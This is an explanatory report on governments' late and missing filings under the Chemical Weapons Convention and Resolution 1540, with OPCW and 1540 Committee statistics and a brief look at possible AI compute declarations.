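# Why governments file treaty declarations late or not at all: the Chemical Weapons Convention, Resolution 1540 and AI compute

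## What the Chemical Weapons Convention and Resolution 1540 require governments to file

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) bans chemical weapons and opens the civilian chemical industry to international inspection. It opened for signature in Paris in January 1993, entered into force on 29 April 1997 and now has 193 parties. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, administers it. The UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 on 28 April 2004. The resolution obliges every UN member to help keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state actors.

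Under both the Chemical Weapons Convention and Resolution 1540, a government passes laws, assigns an office to the work and reports to an international body, which relies largely on what governments send it. Many governments have filed late or not at all. Their reasons are now relevant outside arms control, because governments could one day have a similar duty to declare their AI chips and data centers.

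### Laws, an office and a report on both

Article VII of the *Chemical Weapons Convention* sets out each party's domestic duties. A party must prohibit people and companies on its territory from doing anything the treaty prohibits the state from doing. It must make violations a crime, including when its own nationals commit them abroad. It must name a National Authority, which deals with the OPCW and, in practice, collects and sends the country's declarations. It must also tell the OPCW which legislative and administrative measures it has taken ("Article VII measures").

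Only one of these duties has a deadline. A party must notify the OPCW of its National Authority when the treaty enters into force for that party. Article VII sets no deadline for adopting the laws or reporting on them, and each state is to adopt them through its own constitutional processes, however long those take.

Nor does Article VII spell out what a sufficient law looks like. The parties settled that in 2013, when they agreed on a minimum for every member, including a country with no chemical weapons and no chemical plant worth declaring. The OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) lists these seven initial measures:

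1. definitions of the treaty's terms;
2. a control regime for scheduled and toxic chemicals, with reporting of imports and exports;
3. a prohibition of the activities that the treaty bans;
4. penalties for violations;
5. extension of the criminal law to acts committed abroad;
6. a legal basis for issuing more detailed regulations;
7. the establishment of a National Authority.

Most of this list concerns prosecution. Declarations depend mainly on the control regime, the power to issue regulations and the National Authority. A country with no chemical factories still needs these three, because it may import chemicals that the treaty covers and would have to declare those imports. Countries with declarable plants must adopt additional measures that depend on which plants they have.

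The OPCW collects this information by sending every party a diplomatic note once a year with two tables to fill in, one for the initial measures and one for the additional ones. Governments write their own answers, though the OPCW queries inconsistencies and reviews legal texts. When a government does not answer, the OPCW generally carries over the status it recorded before, so a country's entry can be some years old.

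### What an Article VI declaration contains

Article VI of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires each party to declare to the OPCW its civilian chemical plants, production and trade above set thresholds. What a government must declare depends on where a chemical falls in three lists, called schedules. Article III requires separate declarations about weapons, old munitions and riot control agents.

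Schedule 1 lists warfare agents and their closest precursors, which have little or no peaceful use. A party may hold at most one tonne of them in total, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. Schedule 2 lists chemicals that pose a significant risk but that industry does not make in large commercial quantities, such as thiodiglycol, a precursor of mustard gas. Schedule 3 lists chemicals, such as phosgene, that have been used as weapons or can help to make them, and that industry may also produce in thousands of tonnes.

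The convention also covers a much wider category of sites outside its schedules, called "other chemical production facilities". These sites make ordinary organic chemicals in bulk, and they matter because some could switch to making more dangerous ones. The treaty calls their products unscheduled discrete organic chemicals, a term that includes nearly every carbon compound other than carbon oxides, carbon sulphides and metal carbonates. Sites that make only explosives or hydrocarbons are exempt.

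| Category | Examples | Activity that makes a site declarable | Forecast for the coming year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | sarin, VX, mustard gas, ricin | all permitted production, except laboratory synthesis under 100 g a year for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes | at least 90 days before the year begins |
| Schedule 2 | BZ, amiton, thiodiglycol, arsenic trichloride | producing, processing or consuming more than 1 kg of BZ, 100 kg of another listed toxic chemical, or 1 tonne of a listed precursor | at least 60 days before |
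| Schedule 3 | phosgene, hydrogen cyanide, triethanolamine | producing more than 30 tonnes | at least 60 days before |
| Other facilities | most bulk organic chemicals | making more than 200 tonnes by synthesis, or more than 30 tonnes in one plant of a chemical containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | none |

Governments must file an annual declaration on past activities (ADPA) for all four categories within 90 days of the end of the year. For Schedules 2 and 3, they must also report aggregate national data: the total quantity of each chemical that the country produced, imported and exported (and, for Schedule 2, processed and consumed), with trade broken down by partner country. If a plant adds an unplanned Schedule 2 or 3 activity during the year, the government must give notice five days before the activity begins.

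New members have the tightest timetable. The treaty enters into force for a new member on the 30th day after it deposits its instrument of ratification or accession, and the initial declaration is due within 30 days of that. A government that deposits its papers on 1 March must have a National Authority by 31 March and a list of its chemical plants, with addresses, owners and output, by 30 April. To compile the list, it needs an office that knows the industry and probably a law that compels companies to answer. The treaty sets no deadline for passing that law. The original members had more warning, because the treaty could not enter into force until two years after it opened for signature.

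Under the Verification Annex, a state that has administrative difficulty compiling its list of other chemical production facilities may ask the OPCW's staff, the Technical Secretariat, for help.

Tanzman and Kellman (2000) wrote in *Declaration Requirements of the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a guide for a regional seminar in Beijing, that a country with no chemical industry may never owe more than its initial declarations. Article VI has no wording for a government with nothing to report, but such a government can still send a nil declaration, a short form stating that it has nothing to declare for the period. Only this form lets an outsider distinguish a country with nothing to declare from one that has failed to report.

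### From a chemical plant to The Hague

Suppose that a factory in northern England made 600 tonnes of an unscheduled organic chemical in 2024. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026), part of a series the British government must lay before Parliament each year, describes how that figure would be reported. The Chemical Weapons Act 1996 requires companies, universities and individuals who work with certain toxic chemicals to give the government the information it requests. The UK National Authority, a unit inside the department, deals with about 350 organisations a year and runs a secure online database in which they enter their figures.

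The National Authority then assembles the national declaration and sends it through the OPCW's encrypted channel, the Secure Information Exchange. It sent the declaration for 2024 on 18 March 2025, thirteen days before the deadline. The declaration need not give the exact figure of 600 tonnes, because the treaty requires only a range for this category, here "under 1,000 tonnes". It must also give the site's name, owner, address, main activities and approximate number of plants.

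After that, the OPCW may send inspectors. It picks sites of this kind partly at random and gives the government at least 120 hours' notice. In 2025 it made five routine inspections in the United Kingdom. Three were at producers of discrete organic chemicals, and the inspectors took and analysed samples at one of those three.

Large plants account for little of the data collection. In 2025, 66 British organisations declared discrete organic chemicals, nine declared Schedule 2 activity, one declared Schedule 1 and none declared Schedule 3. By comparison, 253 organisations supplied figures for quantities of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals too small to need their own declaration. These figures reach the OPCW only as part of national totals. The United Kingdom sets no minimum for these quantities, so its National Authority has to know about small users and traders as well as factories.

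This process can fail at any step. Without a law, the factory's owner has no duty to answer and may prefer to keep its output secret from competitors. Without an office, nobody asks for the information or handles the OPCW's reminders. A country may have both the law and the office and still not know which firms cross the thresholds, because nobody has surveyed the industry.

That last task is continuous because plants open, close and change products. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) collects industry's figures, publishes handbooks and runs an online filing system, according to its *Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)* page. It also asks for corrections between annual filings. A plant that will not produce more than 200 tonnes of unscheduled organic chemicals in 2026 can file a form by 14 December. If it does not file, inspectors might arrive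 in the first three months of 2027, before the United States has submitted its declaration for 2026.

Staffing is another problem. Some governments told the OPCW in 2025 that they struggled to assess and report the state of their own laws because they were short of people, technical expertise and usable records. An office of one or two officials can formally satisfy Article VII but lose all its knowledge of the national chemical industry when one of them changes jobs.

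To the OPCW in The Hague, these failures look alike, because a missing or thin declaration could equally come from a country with nothing to declare. Tanzman and Kellman explain how this makes cheating harder to detect. Each government reports its trade in Schedule 3 chemicals by partner country, so complete, punctual declarations let the OPCW follow up ambiguities with little effort. If many governments file late or inaccurately, signs of a serious violation get lost among clerical errors. Tanzman and Kellman also argue that filing benefits the state that does it. Inspectors who find a declaration accurate have less reason to ask for access to the rest of the site, and a good record may help a government head off a challenge inspection, which another party can request when it suspects a breach.

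### Resolution 1540

Resolution 1540 has no schedules, thresholds or annual forms. It concerns non-state actors such as terrorist groups, smugglers and rogue suppliers. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)* requires all states to refrain from supporting non-state actors that try to develop, acquire or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons and their means of delivery. States must adopt and enforce effective laws against such attempts. In the passages that Gibson and Shirazyan quote, these include laws against taking part as an accomplice or financier. States must also set up domestic controls over related materials, with security and physical protection where the materials are kept and checks at the border and on exports.

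The Council "decides" that states shall do these things, but it only "calls upon" them to report on the steps they have taken or intend to take. Lawyers usually read "calls upon" as an exhortation, though Gibson and Shirazyan describe reporting as a requirement, and many governments may have understood it that way. First reports were due within six months, by 28 October 2004, to the 1540 Committee, which the Council created from its own members. In four later resolutions, most recently in 2022, the Council has repeated its call to the states that missed that date.

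The 1540 Committee's *Guidelines for Reporting* set no template, so each state decides the format and contents of its report. Some governments write a narrative, some fill in the Committee's table and some combine the two. States do not have to report annually, but the Committee encourages those that have sent a first report to add information when appropriate or at its request.

That table is the 1540 matrix, in which the Committee records, field by field, the measures it knows of in each country. It resembles the tables that the OPCW sends out for Article VII, but the Committee's *1540 Matrices* page states that the matrices are not a tool for measuring compliance, and that a voluntary commitment recorded there creates no legal obligation. The Committee also publishes national action plans, in which governments set out what they mean to do next, under the heading "voluntary". It keeps a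 list of national points of contact, the nearest thing in this system to a National Authority, but the 2004 resolution does not oblige a state to name one.

A CWC party must file under both the convention and Resolution 1540. The resolution does not change the rights or obligations of CWC parties, so a report to the Security Council's 1540 Committee does not replace a declaration to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons.

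### A treaty and a Council decision

The CWC binds a state because that state chose to join. Its government signed or acceded, and its constitutional process, often a vote in parliament, approved this. That gave officials or legislators at least one occasion to ask which ministry would implement the treaty and under what law, although the CWC does not require an answer before ratification.

Resolution 1540 gave no such occasion. The Council adopted it under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which made it binding on all UN members, as Chatham House's *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004) explains. This route was attractive because treaties usually take far longer. A small group of states negotiated the text over seven months. *Appendix 11A*, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), reports that at an open meeting six days before the vote, most delegations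 that spoke agreed that the substance was important, and most also had reservations about the Council legislating for all states.

The resolution covered every UN member from its first day, including governments that had not helped draft it and had no office ready to carry it out. Chatham House wrote that September, before the first reports were due, that its effect would depend largely on whether the Committee and supportive states could get it implemented worldwide. The treaty, by contrast, bound only governments that chose to join, but it gave them exact forms to fill in and deadlines to meet.

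### What a compute declaration would be

A compute declaration is a proposed statement by a government of the AI chips and data centers on its territory or under its control. If it followed Article VI of the CWC, it would need a threshold, perhaps a number of chips or an amount of electrical power, above which a site must be declared. It would give the owner, location and quantity of computing hardware for each such site, along with national totals, imports and exports of chips by partner country, and possibly a forecast for the coming year. The details are not settled, and proposed designs differ. As of October 2026, no treaty or Security Council decision in force requires any government to file a compute declaration. The CWC covers only chemicals and the plants that make or use them, and Resolution 1540 covers only nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, their means of delivery and related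 materials. Governments that have asked for figures on AI computing have asked companies, under domestic rules.

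## The filing record under the Chemical Weapons Convention, 1997 to 2026

Under Article VII, the OPCW tracks which governments have named a National Authority, passed laws to implement the treaty and reported both to the organisation. Under Article VI, it tracks which governments send their annual declarations on past activities, and when. Almost every party has now named a National Authority, and about two-thirds have a full set of basic laws. Roughly a quarter of the governments that send annual declarations miss the deadline, about half of those by more than a month.

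### Laws and offices

| Date | Parties | Reported their measures | Law covers all key areas (old criteria) | Law covers all initial measures (criteria since 2013) | National Authority named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 1997 | 87 | 0 | – | – | – |
| Dec 1997 | 103 | 24 (23%) | – | – | – |
| Nov 1998 | 120 | 40 (33%) | – | – | – |
| May 2000 | 133 | 48 (36%) | – | – | – |
| Oct 2002 | 145 | 70 (48%) | 39 (27%) | – | – |
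| Oct 2003 | 154 | 94 (61%) | 51 (33%) | – | 126 (82%) |
| Oct 2005 | 174 | 105 (60%) | 59 (34%) | – | 147 (84%) |
| 2006 | 181 | 112 (62%) | 72 (40%) | – | 172 (95%) |
| Aug 2007 | 182 | 120 (66%) | 77 (42%) | – | 173 (95%) |
| 2013 | 189 | 148 (78%) | – | 107 (57%) | – |
| July 2024 | 193 | 183 (95%) | – | 128 (66%) | 192 (99%) |
| July 2025 | 193 | 184 (95%) | – | 130 (67%) | 192 (99%) |

The figures up to October 2005 come mostly from the OPCW's *Report on the Plan of Action Regarding the Implementation of Article VII* (2005). The figures for 2006 and 2007, and the 2003 figure for National Authorities, come from the OPCW's *Report to the Conference of the States Parties at its Twelfth Session* (2007). The last three rows come from the overviews of Article VII that the OPCW published in 2024 and 2025. A dash means that these reports give no figure.

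Between 2003 and 2007, 26 governments reported their measures for the first time, but the share of parties that had reported rose only from 61% to 66%, because 28 countries joined in the same years and most new members had nothing to report yet. The OPCW called this a statistical inaccuracy and recalculated the 2003 figure against the 182 members of 2007, which changed the rise from 5 percentage points to 14. The recalculation is also flawed, because it counts 28 countries as having failed in 2003 to report under a treaty they had not yet joined.

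The 87 countries that were already members in May 1997 are a more informative group. In May 2000 the OPCW had reports from 48 governments. Even if all 48 were founding members, at least 39 of the 87 had still told the OPCW nothing about their laws three years after the treaty entered into force. By the same arithmetic, at least 28 founding members had no complete law on record in October 2005, after eight and a half years. The true numbers must be higher, because some of the reports came from countries that joined later.

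A government that has not reported its laws against chemical weapons may still have them. Sims (2003), in *The Importance of National Implementing Legislation for the Chemical Weapons Convention*, counted 68 parties, 45% of the total, as failing to comply with the duty to report, and called the situation unacceptable. That is a harsh verdict, since the duty has no deadline. The OPCW was more cautious in its annual report for 2001, which Sims quotes, saying that it did not formally know what the law was in the countries that had not reported. Its legal office had sent governments questionnaires about their laws. Of the 86 that replied, 11 had no law enforcing any part of the ban on chemical weapons, and only 57 enforced the rule that a buyer in a non-member country must certify what it will do with Schedule 3 chemicals.

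Parties to the convention set up National Authorities much faster than they passed laws to implement it. In October 2005, 27 parties had no National Authority. A year later, with a 2003 action plan for completing this work under way, the number was nine. Today only Somalia has none. A government can usually name an office by sending a letter, whereas a law needs drafters, agreement among ministries and time in parliament. So 62 countries now have a National Authority but an incomplete set of basic laws, and 26 of those have reported no implementing law.

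The laws that governments pass first do the least for declarations. In 2007, 115 parties had penalties for breaking the ban on chemical weapons, but only 89 could punish a company for failing to declare. The order was much the same in 2025, when the OPCW recorded 150 parties with full penalties for breaches of the weapons ban, 133 with rules for reporting trade in Schedule 2 chemicals, and 118 with a regime for declaring other chemical production facilities, which make up most of the sites on the OPCW's list. Some of the countries without such a regime have no plants to declare. But the OPCW says that some countries with declarable plants have yet to report any of the additional measures those plants require. It does not say how many.

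### Why the series breaks in 2013

The parties replaced the old criteria in 2013 because they considered them obsolete and ineffective. Before that, the OPCW counted a law as complete if it covered all the areas key to enforcing the convention. Since then, it has measured every country against the seven initial measures and kept a separate list for duties that concern plants.

The share of parties with complete laws therefore rises from 42% in 2007 to 57% in 2013, but these figures don't show how much of the rise comes from new legislation. A country with a large chemical industry can now count as complete on the initial measures while still lacking the rules that require its factories to make declarations.

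The column for reported measures also changed in meaning. The 105 governments in the 2005 count had adopted measures and reported them to the OPCW. By 2025, the OPCW was also counting governments that had written only to say which measures they had yet to adopt. Eighteen of the 184 submissions come from countries with no implementing law on record. The 95% in the last row is therefore a good measure of how many governments have written to the OPCW, but it overstates how many have implementing laws.

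In the new series, the number of parties with all the initial measures rose from 107 to 130 in twelve years, or about two a year. At that pace the remaining 63 would need another three decades. Some of the increase may not reflect new laws, because the OPCW can upgrade a country when it learns more about it. In 2025 it upgraded the Philippines and Samoa to complete coverage after considering their latest submissions and reviewing what it knew of their legal frameworks.

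The 63 parties without complete laws include 27 of the 52 African parties, 15 of the 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean, 18 of the 56 in Asia, and three of the 29 in the Western group (Andorra, Iceland and San Marino). All 23 Eastern European parties have complete laws.

A draft law also does not mean that a law is close. In July 2006, a bill in Antigua and Barbuda had passed its first reading and was due for debate the next month, and that September Afghanistan's justice ministry was considering a preliminary draft. In 2025 the OPCW still listed both countries as having draft legislation under consideration. Afghanistan had reported no law, and Antigua and Barbuda's law covered only some of the initial measures. Of the 27 countries with no law on record, 25 have told the OPCW at some point that a draft exists. The Gambia, the Niger and Somalia have dropped their drafts and said they will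 start again.

These entries are also the most out of date. The number of governments answering the OPCW's annual request for an update rose from 53 in 2014 to 105 in 2022 and 136 in 2025. But only nine of the 27 countries without a law replied in 2025, compared with more than three-quarters of the other parties. The year before, 14 of 29 countries without a law replied, according to the OPCW's previous overview.

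### How late the annual declarations arrive

Lateness can be measured more exactly for annual declarations, because the OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) lists when each government filed. By the 31 March 2025 deadline for 2024 declarations, 69 governments with something to declare had filed, and seven others had sent nil declarations. A year later the totals were 90 and 11, so 21 of the 90 governments with something to declare, or 23%, had filed late. For 2025, 66 governments with something to declare had filed by the deadline of 31 March 2026, and six had sent nil declarations.

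Those 21 late filers are a mixed group:

| Days after 31 March 2025 | Governments with declarable activities |
|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | Belgium, Iraq, Ireland, Jordan, Latvia, Oman, Singapore |
| 16 to 29 | Denmark, Lithuania, Viet Nam |
| 35 to 64 | Bahrain, Ecuador, Guatemala, Nigeria, Tunisia |
| 99 to 123 | Azerbaijan, Indonesia, Myanmar, Serbia |
| 233 | Turkmenistan |
| 364 | Kuwait |

A week's delay does not matter to the OPCW for most purposes. Belgium, Iraq and Latvia missed the deadline by a single day. Eleven governments were more than a month late, and Kuwait sent its figures for 2024 one day before its figures for 2025 were due. Six of the eleven reported only national totals for scheduled chemicals and no plants. These totals can be harder to compile than a list of factories because they depend on many small importers and users, as the British figures suggest.

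The long delays come from countries with little or no Schedule 2 or 3 industry. For 2026, 41 governments sent forecasts for Schedule 2 or 3 plants, including four that forecast nothing. Only four of the 41 (Belgium, Denmark, Latvia and Singapore) filed their 2024 figures late, none by more than 16 days. Of the other 49 governments that declared activities for 2024, 17 were late, and they account for all eleven long delays. The United States sent its first industrial declaration years late, but it filed its 2024 figures on time, finishing on 28 March 2025. China, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea were also on time. Many of the 41 are rich countries with long-established ministries, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of a large industry from that of a capable government.

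Governments file forecasts on time more often than they file figures for past years on time. Three of the 24 governments that filed a forecast for Schedule 1 facilities in 2026 missed the deadline, as did two of the 37 with Schedule 2 or 3 activities to forecast. Belgium was late with both. Forecasts cover only plants that the National Authority already deals with and leave out trade, which probably explains part of the difference.

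Governments that file late tend to do so again. Of the 21 that filed late for 2024, 14 were again missing from the OPCW's list on 31 March 2026, while the other seven, including Kuwait, filed on time. Ten governments that had met the deadline for 2024 were missing a year later: Colombia, the Dominican Republic, Ethiopia, Georgia, Iran, Libya, Panama, the Seychelles, the United Arab Emirates and Uzbekistan. Altogether, 24 of the 90 governments that declared activities for 2024 had sent nothing for 2025 by the deadline, though a few of them may have had nothing to declare for 2025.

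In November 2007, the OPCW's Executive Council adopted a decision on timely submission that asked governments expecting difficulties to tell the OPCW as early as possible what the problem was. Few governments have done so. By the deadline of 31 March 2026, only Ireland, Nigeria and Singapore had told the OPCW of difficulties, and all three had also been late the previous year. The Director-General still reports to the Council on how the decision is working. The latest report covering a full year is the OPCW's *Status Report on the Timely Submission by States Parties of Declarations* (2025).

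Older figures count the governments that filed, but not how many filed on time. In 2006, 79 of 181 parties had submitted an annual declaration, and by August 2007, 82 of 182 had. In 2024, 102 did so, 76 of them by the deadline, according to the OPCW's annual report for 2024 (2025). Including nil declarations, there were 76, 76 and 72 on-time filings in the last three rounds. Governments have done better with the initial declaration, which is due soon after joining. In 2007, 16 of the 182 parties had not sent any part of it, and at the end of 2024 only one party had not provided one.

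### The governments that sent nothing

For 2024, 92 of the 193 parties filed no annual declaration, not even a nil one. Most of them may not have been required to file, but the OPCW's lists do not show which ones were.

The OPCW found from the declarations for 2023 that 124 parties had traded in Schedule 3 chemicals. Only 102 governments sent an annual declaration during 2024, so at least 22 of the 124 appear in the record only because a trading partner named them. Some of them will have bought too little to owe a declaration, so they are countries worth asking about rather than confirmed violators.

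The filing record looks better when measured by plants instead of countries. In the 2024 round, 96.3% of the parties known to have declarable "other chemical production facilities" updated all or part of their lists, and those updates covered 99.5% of the declarable sites. The OPCW knew of 4,617 such sites at the end of 2024, so updates were missing for roughly 23 of them, in perhaps three countries.

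The 99.5% is a share of the plants the OPCW already knows about. In 2005 the OPCW reported that some parties had not yet declared relevant industrial facilities. A plant no government has declared is missing from both the numerator and the denominator. Routine inspections do not correct for this, because inspectors choose the sites from the same list of known plants.

### Errors in what governments file

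A declaration filed on time can still be wrong. The OPCW checks declarations by comparing a government's answers with its earlier ones, comparing importers' figures with exporters', and sending inspectors.

In both 2024 and 2025, some governments described their Article VII laws as less complete than they had in earlier years. Some amended their answers after the OPCW contacted them. The OPCW attributes the contradictions partly to poor record-keeping. They are also easier to spot on the online platform it launched in 2020, which displays past answers next to new ones. The OPCW has not published the number of governments involved.

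The OPCW's figures for parties with legal rules that let them make initial declarations about industrial plants are unreliable. They fall from 177 in 2013 to 159 in 2025, but this does not show that 18 governments had overstated their laws and later corrected themselves. Only 142 parties had any implementing law in 2013, so the 177 cannot be a count of laws. It may be a count of governments that had sent an initial declaration, which already stood at 159 in 2007. The 2025 figure is also too high, because these rules belong to the additional measures and only 126 parties have adopted any of those.

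Comparing trade figures produces harder evidence. If, for example, Brazil reports exporting 400 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical to Chile, Chile should report importing 400 tonnes from Brazil. If Chile reports 250 tonnes, or nothing, the OPCW records a discrepancy. The declarations for 2023 contained 1,613 transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals between parties, of which 807 were above the declaration threshold. The OPCW found discrepancies in 567 of those 807 (70%), involving 89 parties.

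A 70 percent mismatch rate is high for a system meant to let countries check their records against each other. Many of the mismatches must be innocent, because when a cargo leaves port in December and arrives in January, the two countries record it in different years. The rate also counts a 40-tonne cargo the same as a 4,000-tonne one, so it does not show how much of the chemical trade is in dispute. Still, a diversion to a weapons programme would first appear as one more discrepancy among several hundred, the danger that Tanzman and Kellman described in 2000.

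Transfers of Schedule 1 chemicals show that the two sides can agree. Both governments must notify the OPCW before a shipment and declare it afterwards. In the same year, both did so for 28 of the 29 transfers. This success might not carry over to bulk trade, because there were so few transfers and most of the 17 countries involved have experienced National Authorities.

Inspectors also found errors. They visited 200 industrial sites in 2024, and in 108 of those inspections they recommended that the government add information to its declaration. More than half of the declarations they checked were therefore incomplete in some way. That rate may not hold for all 5,502 declared facilities, because inspectors visit a much larger share of Schedule 1 and 2 sites than of ordinary chemical plants. Three more visits were unnecessary, because errors in the declarations had made the sites look inspectable.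 The OPCW recorded no "uncertainties", its term for unresolved doubts about compliance, but it listed 11 inspections with issues that needed further attention.

None of these checks is designed to find a deliberate lie. If a government omits a site from its declaration and its suppliers also report nothing, there is no mismatch to detect. The OPCW learned this when Syria repeatedly amended the declaration of its weapons programme.

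### The 2020 additions to Schedule 1

A country that finished its legislation years ago can fall behind again when the treaty changes. In November 2019 the parties agreed to add new chemicals to Schedule 1, including Novichok-type nerve agents. The change took effect for every party on 7 June 2020, 180 days after the Director-General notified governments, and no government had to ratify it.

Changes to the treaty's lists of chemicals did not always apply automatically in national law. The OPCW found four ways that national laws refer to the chemicals. Some countries' laws refer directly to the treaty's lists, so a change can apply without any further step. Other countries copy the lists into an annex of the law, a regulation, or a national list of controlled goods, and someone has to amend the copy. If the copy is in an act of parliament, parliament may have to amend the act to add a chemical.

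By July 2025, five years after the change took effect, the OPCW knew of 82 of the 193 parties (43%) that had implemented it, either by amending their laws or because their laws needed no amendment. Another 12 were still working on it. The remaining 99, including all 27 countries with no implementing law, had either not made the change or not told the OPCW. The 82 is a minimum because some of the governments that have not reported may have laws that update automatically.

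Eastern Europe shows the effect most clearly. All 23 of its parties have complete basic laws, but only 12 had put the additions into effect. The figures elsewhere were 21 of 29 in the Western group, 17 of 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean, 19 of 56 in Asia and 13 of 52 in Africa. Until a government updates its list, it must declare any production of the new chemicals to the OPCW but may have no legal power to make a laboratory report it.

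## The filing record under Resolution 1540, 2004 to 2026

By March 2026, 185 of the 193 UN members had sent the 1540 Committee a first report on their laws and controls to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state actors. That is a far higher rate than for annual chemical declarations, but it is weaker evidence that governments are meeting their obligations. A first report counts toward the total whatever it contains, and few governments keep theirs up to date. In 2016 the Committee had recorded fewer than half the measures it looks for, and its experts had found some of those in public sources rather than in governments' reports.

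### First reports

The table gives the number of first reports that had arrived by several dates after the deadline of October 2004.

| Date | First reports received | Governments missing | Time since the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | more than 160 | about 30 | 5 years |
| April 2011 | 168 | 25 | 6½ years |
| April 2016 | 176 | 17 | 11½ years |
| 2022 | 185 | 8 | 18 years |
| March 2026 | 185 | 8 | 21 years |

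The figures for 2011 and 2016 come from the 1540 Committee's *Report of the Security Council Committee established pursuant to resolution 1540 (2004)* (2016), which reviews the period between them. Those for 2009 and 2022 come from *UNSCR 1540 Compass* (2024), a journal published by UNICRI, the UN's crime research institute. The latest figure comes from *Non-Proliferation* (2026), a briefing by Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council's work.

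Most governments filed within about four years of the deadline. The Committee received only 19 reports of any kind between January 2009 and April 2011, so at least 149 of the 168 governments that had filed by April 2011 had done so by the end of 2008.

Another eight governments filed a first report between April 2011 and April 2016, and nine more did so by 2022. Mozambique sent the 185th, according to a United Nations summary of a Council meeting. That was about 17 years after the deadline.

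No government has filed a first report since then. The 1540 Committee tried to change that by writing to the eight governments that had never filed in June 2024, and its chair met several of them that year, according to its *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair of the Committee* (2025). The Committee wrote to all eight again in September 2025, as it told governments at an open briefing the next month (1540 Committee, 2025).

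In its 2025 briefings the Committee said that eight governments had still not filed, but it did not name them. All eight must be among the 17 that had not filed by April 2016, because no country has joined the UN since 2011. Thirteen of those 17 were in Africa, three in the Asia-Pacific region and one in Latin America and the Caribbean, so at least four of the eight are African.

### What counts as a report

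The Committee's guidelines set no template, so one government could send a single page stating that it has no nuclear, chemical or biological weapons and supports no terrorists, while another could list its statutes, licensing offices and penalties for every part of the resolution. Each would count as one report in the total.

The Committee acknowledged in its 2016 review that the reports contain "varying degrees of information", and some appear to contain little. The resolution's first demand is that states not support non-state actors that seek weapons of mass destruction, and a government can state its commitment to that in one sentence. In 2016, 176 governments had filed reports, but the Committee had an explicit commitment on record from only 139. At least 37 governments had therefore filed without clearly stating that commitment.

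Many of the reports are also old. Governments had sent 430 by April 2016, counting first reports and later additions, and 331 (77%) arrived between 2004 and 2008. Of the 176 governments that had filed, 63 had reported only once, 27 twice and 86 more than twice. If one of those 63 governments passed a law after its only report, the law would enter the Committee's records only if someone else noticed it.

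### What the matrices contain

The 1540 matrix is a better guide than the number of reports, because it shows which measures the 1540 Committee has found in each country. In 2016 the matrix had 332 fields for each state, or 64,076 for all UN members. The Committee had recorded measures in 30,632 of them, or 48%, up from about 41% in 2011.

By 2016 the Committee had recorded more than 300 measures for 17 states, but 150 or fewer for 110. Only 17 governments had not submitted a report by then, so at least 93 of those 110 had submitted one and still had fewer than half of the fields filled.

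The gaps also depend on the kind of measure:

| Part of the resolution | Fields per state | All weapons | Nuclear | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibitions on non-state actors | 78 | 66% | 61% | 74% | 62% |
| Accounting for materials and keeping them secure | 98 | 42% | 53% | 40% | 27% |
| Border and export controls | 156 | 43% | 44% | 44% | 40% |
| Total | 332 | 48% | 51% | 50% | 42% |

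For the prohibitions, the Committee checks whether a country has a law against each of twelve acts, such as making, acquiring, transporting or financing a weapon, and whether it has penalties for each. It repeats these checks for each kind of weapon, which together account for 72 of the 78 fields. One law can therefore fill many fields. The other two parts require more than a criminal code. To account for dangerous materials, a government must know how much exists and who holds it. It needs the same information before it can file a chemical declaration.

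The number of states with a legal measure in place in 2016 makes the difference more concrete:

| Legal measure | Nuclear | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on use by non-state actors | 151 | 175 | 152 |
| Accounting for production | 179 | 104 | 52 |
| Physical protection of materials | 94 | 55 | 50 |
| Border controls | 178 | 179 | 176 |
| Export control law | 137 | 130 | 103 |
| Export licensing | 114 | 112 | 83 |
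| List of controlled materials | 94 | 108 | 77 |

Although 175 governments had banned terrorists from using chemical weapons, only 55 had rules on guarding the chemicals that could be used to make them. The Committee wrote that it was particularly concerned about chemical security because the numbers had barely changed since 2011. Nearly every state had some law on border controls, probably because ordinary customs law meets much of that requirement. Far fewer had a licensing system or a list of goods for customs officers to stop.

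The Committee recorded 179 states as having a legal framework to account for nuclear production, an apparent exception to this pattern. The figure is high mostly because the Committee counts safeguards agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which most of these states have, as the legal framework. Only 108 states had penalties to enforce the accounting rules.

Other treaties explain much of the rest of the matrix. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires governments to ban the manufacture and transfer of chemical weapons, and 161 states had a law against manufacture and 159 against transfer. It does not require them to ban transport, and only 106 had done so. No nuclear treaty covers missiles and other means of delivering nuclear weapons, and only 41 states had a law on those. Governments seem to have done best where a treaty already required them to pass a law, and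 worst where only the resolution did. They did not ignore the resolution's own requirements altogether, since the number of states with a ban on transporting chemical weapons had more than doubled from 50 in 2011.

Some filled fields also overstate what the law covers. Many governments rely on laws against financing terrorism to show that they prohibit the financing of weapons of mass destruction. These laws generally require proof of terrorist intent, which Resolution 1540 does not, so they might not cover a smuggler who wanted only money.

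The share of possible measures that the Committee had recorded varied widely by region, from 85% for the group of Western European and other states and 80% for Eastern Europe to 41% for the Asia-Pacific region, 39% for Latin America and the Caribbean and 28% for Africa. The gap was wider for border and export controls, at 90% for the Western group and 18% for Africa. But states with low totals in 2011 were catching up, gaining about 12 percentage points on average by 2016, while those with high totals gained about four.

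These percentages partly reflect what each country has to control. The same 332 fields apply to every state, whether or not it has a nuclear reactor or a chemical industry. One UN regional group had about 500 civil nuclear facilities in 2016 and another had four, and the Committee found that groups with less nuclear energy also had fewer controls on nuclear materials. A country with no reactor has little need for rules on guarding one. This reasoning applies less to border controls, because smugglers can send goods through a country that makes none of them. The Committee suggested in 2016 that taking account of such differences would give a better picture of implementation.

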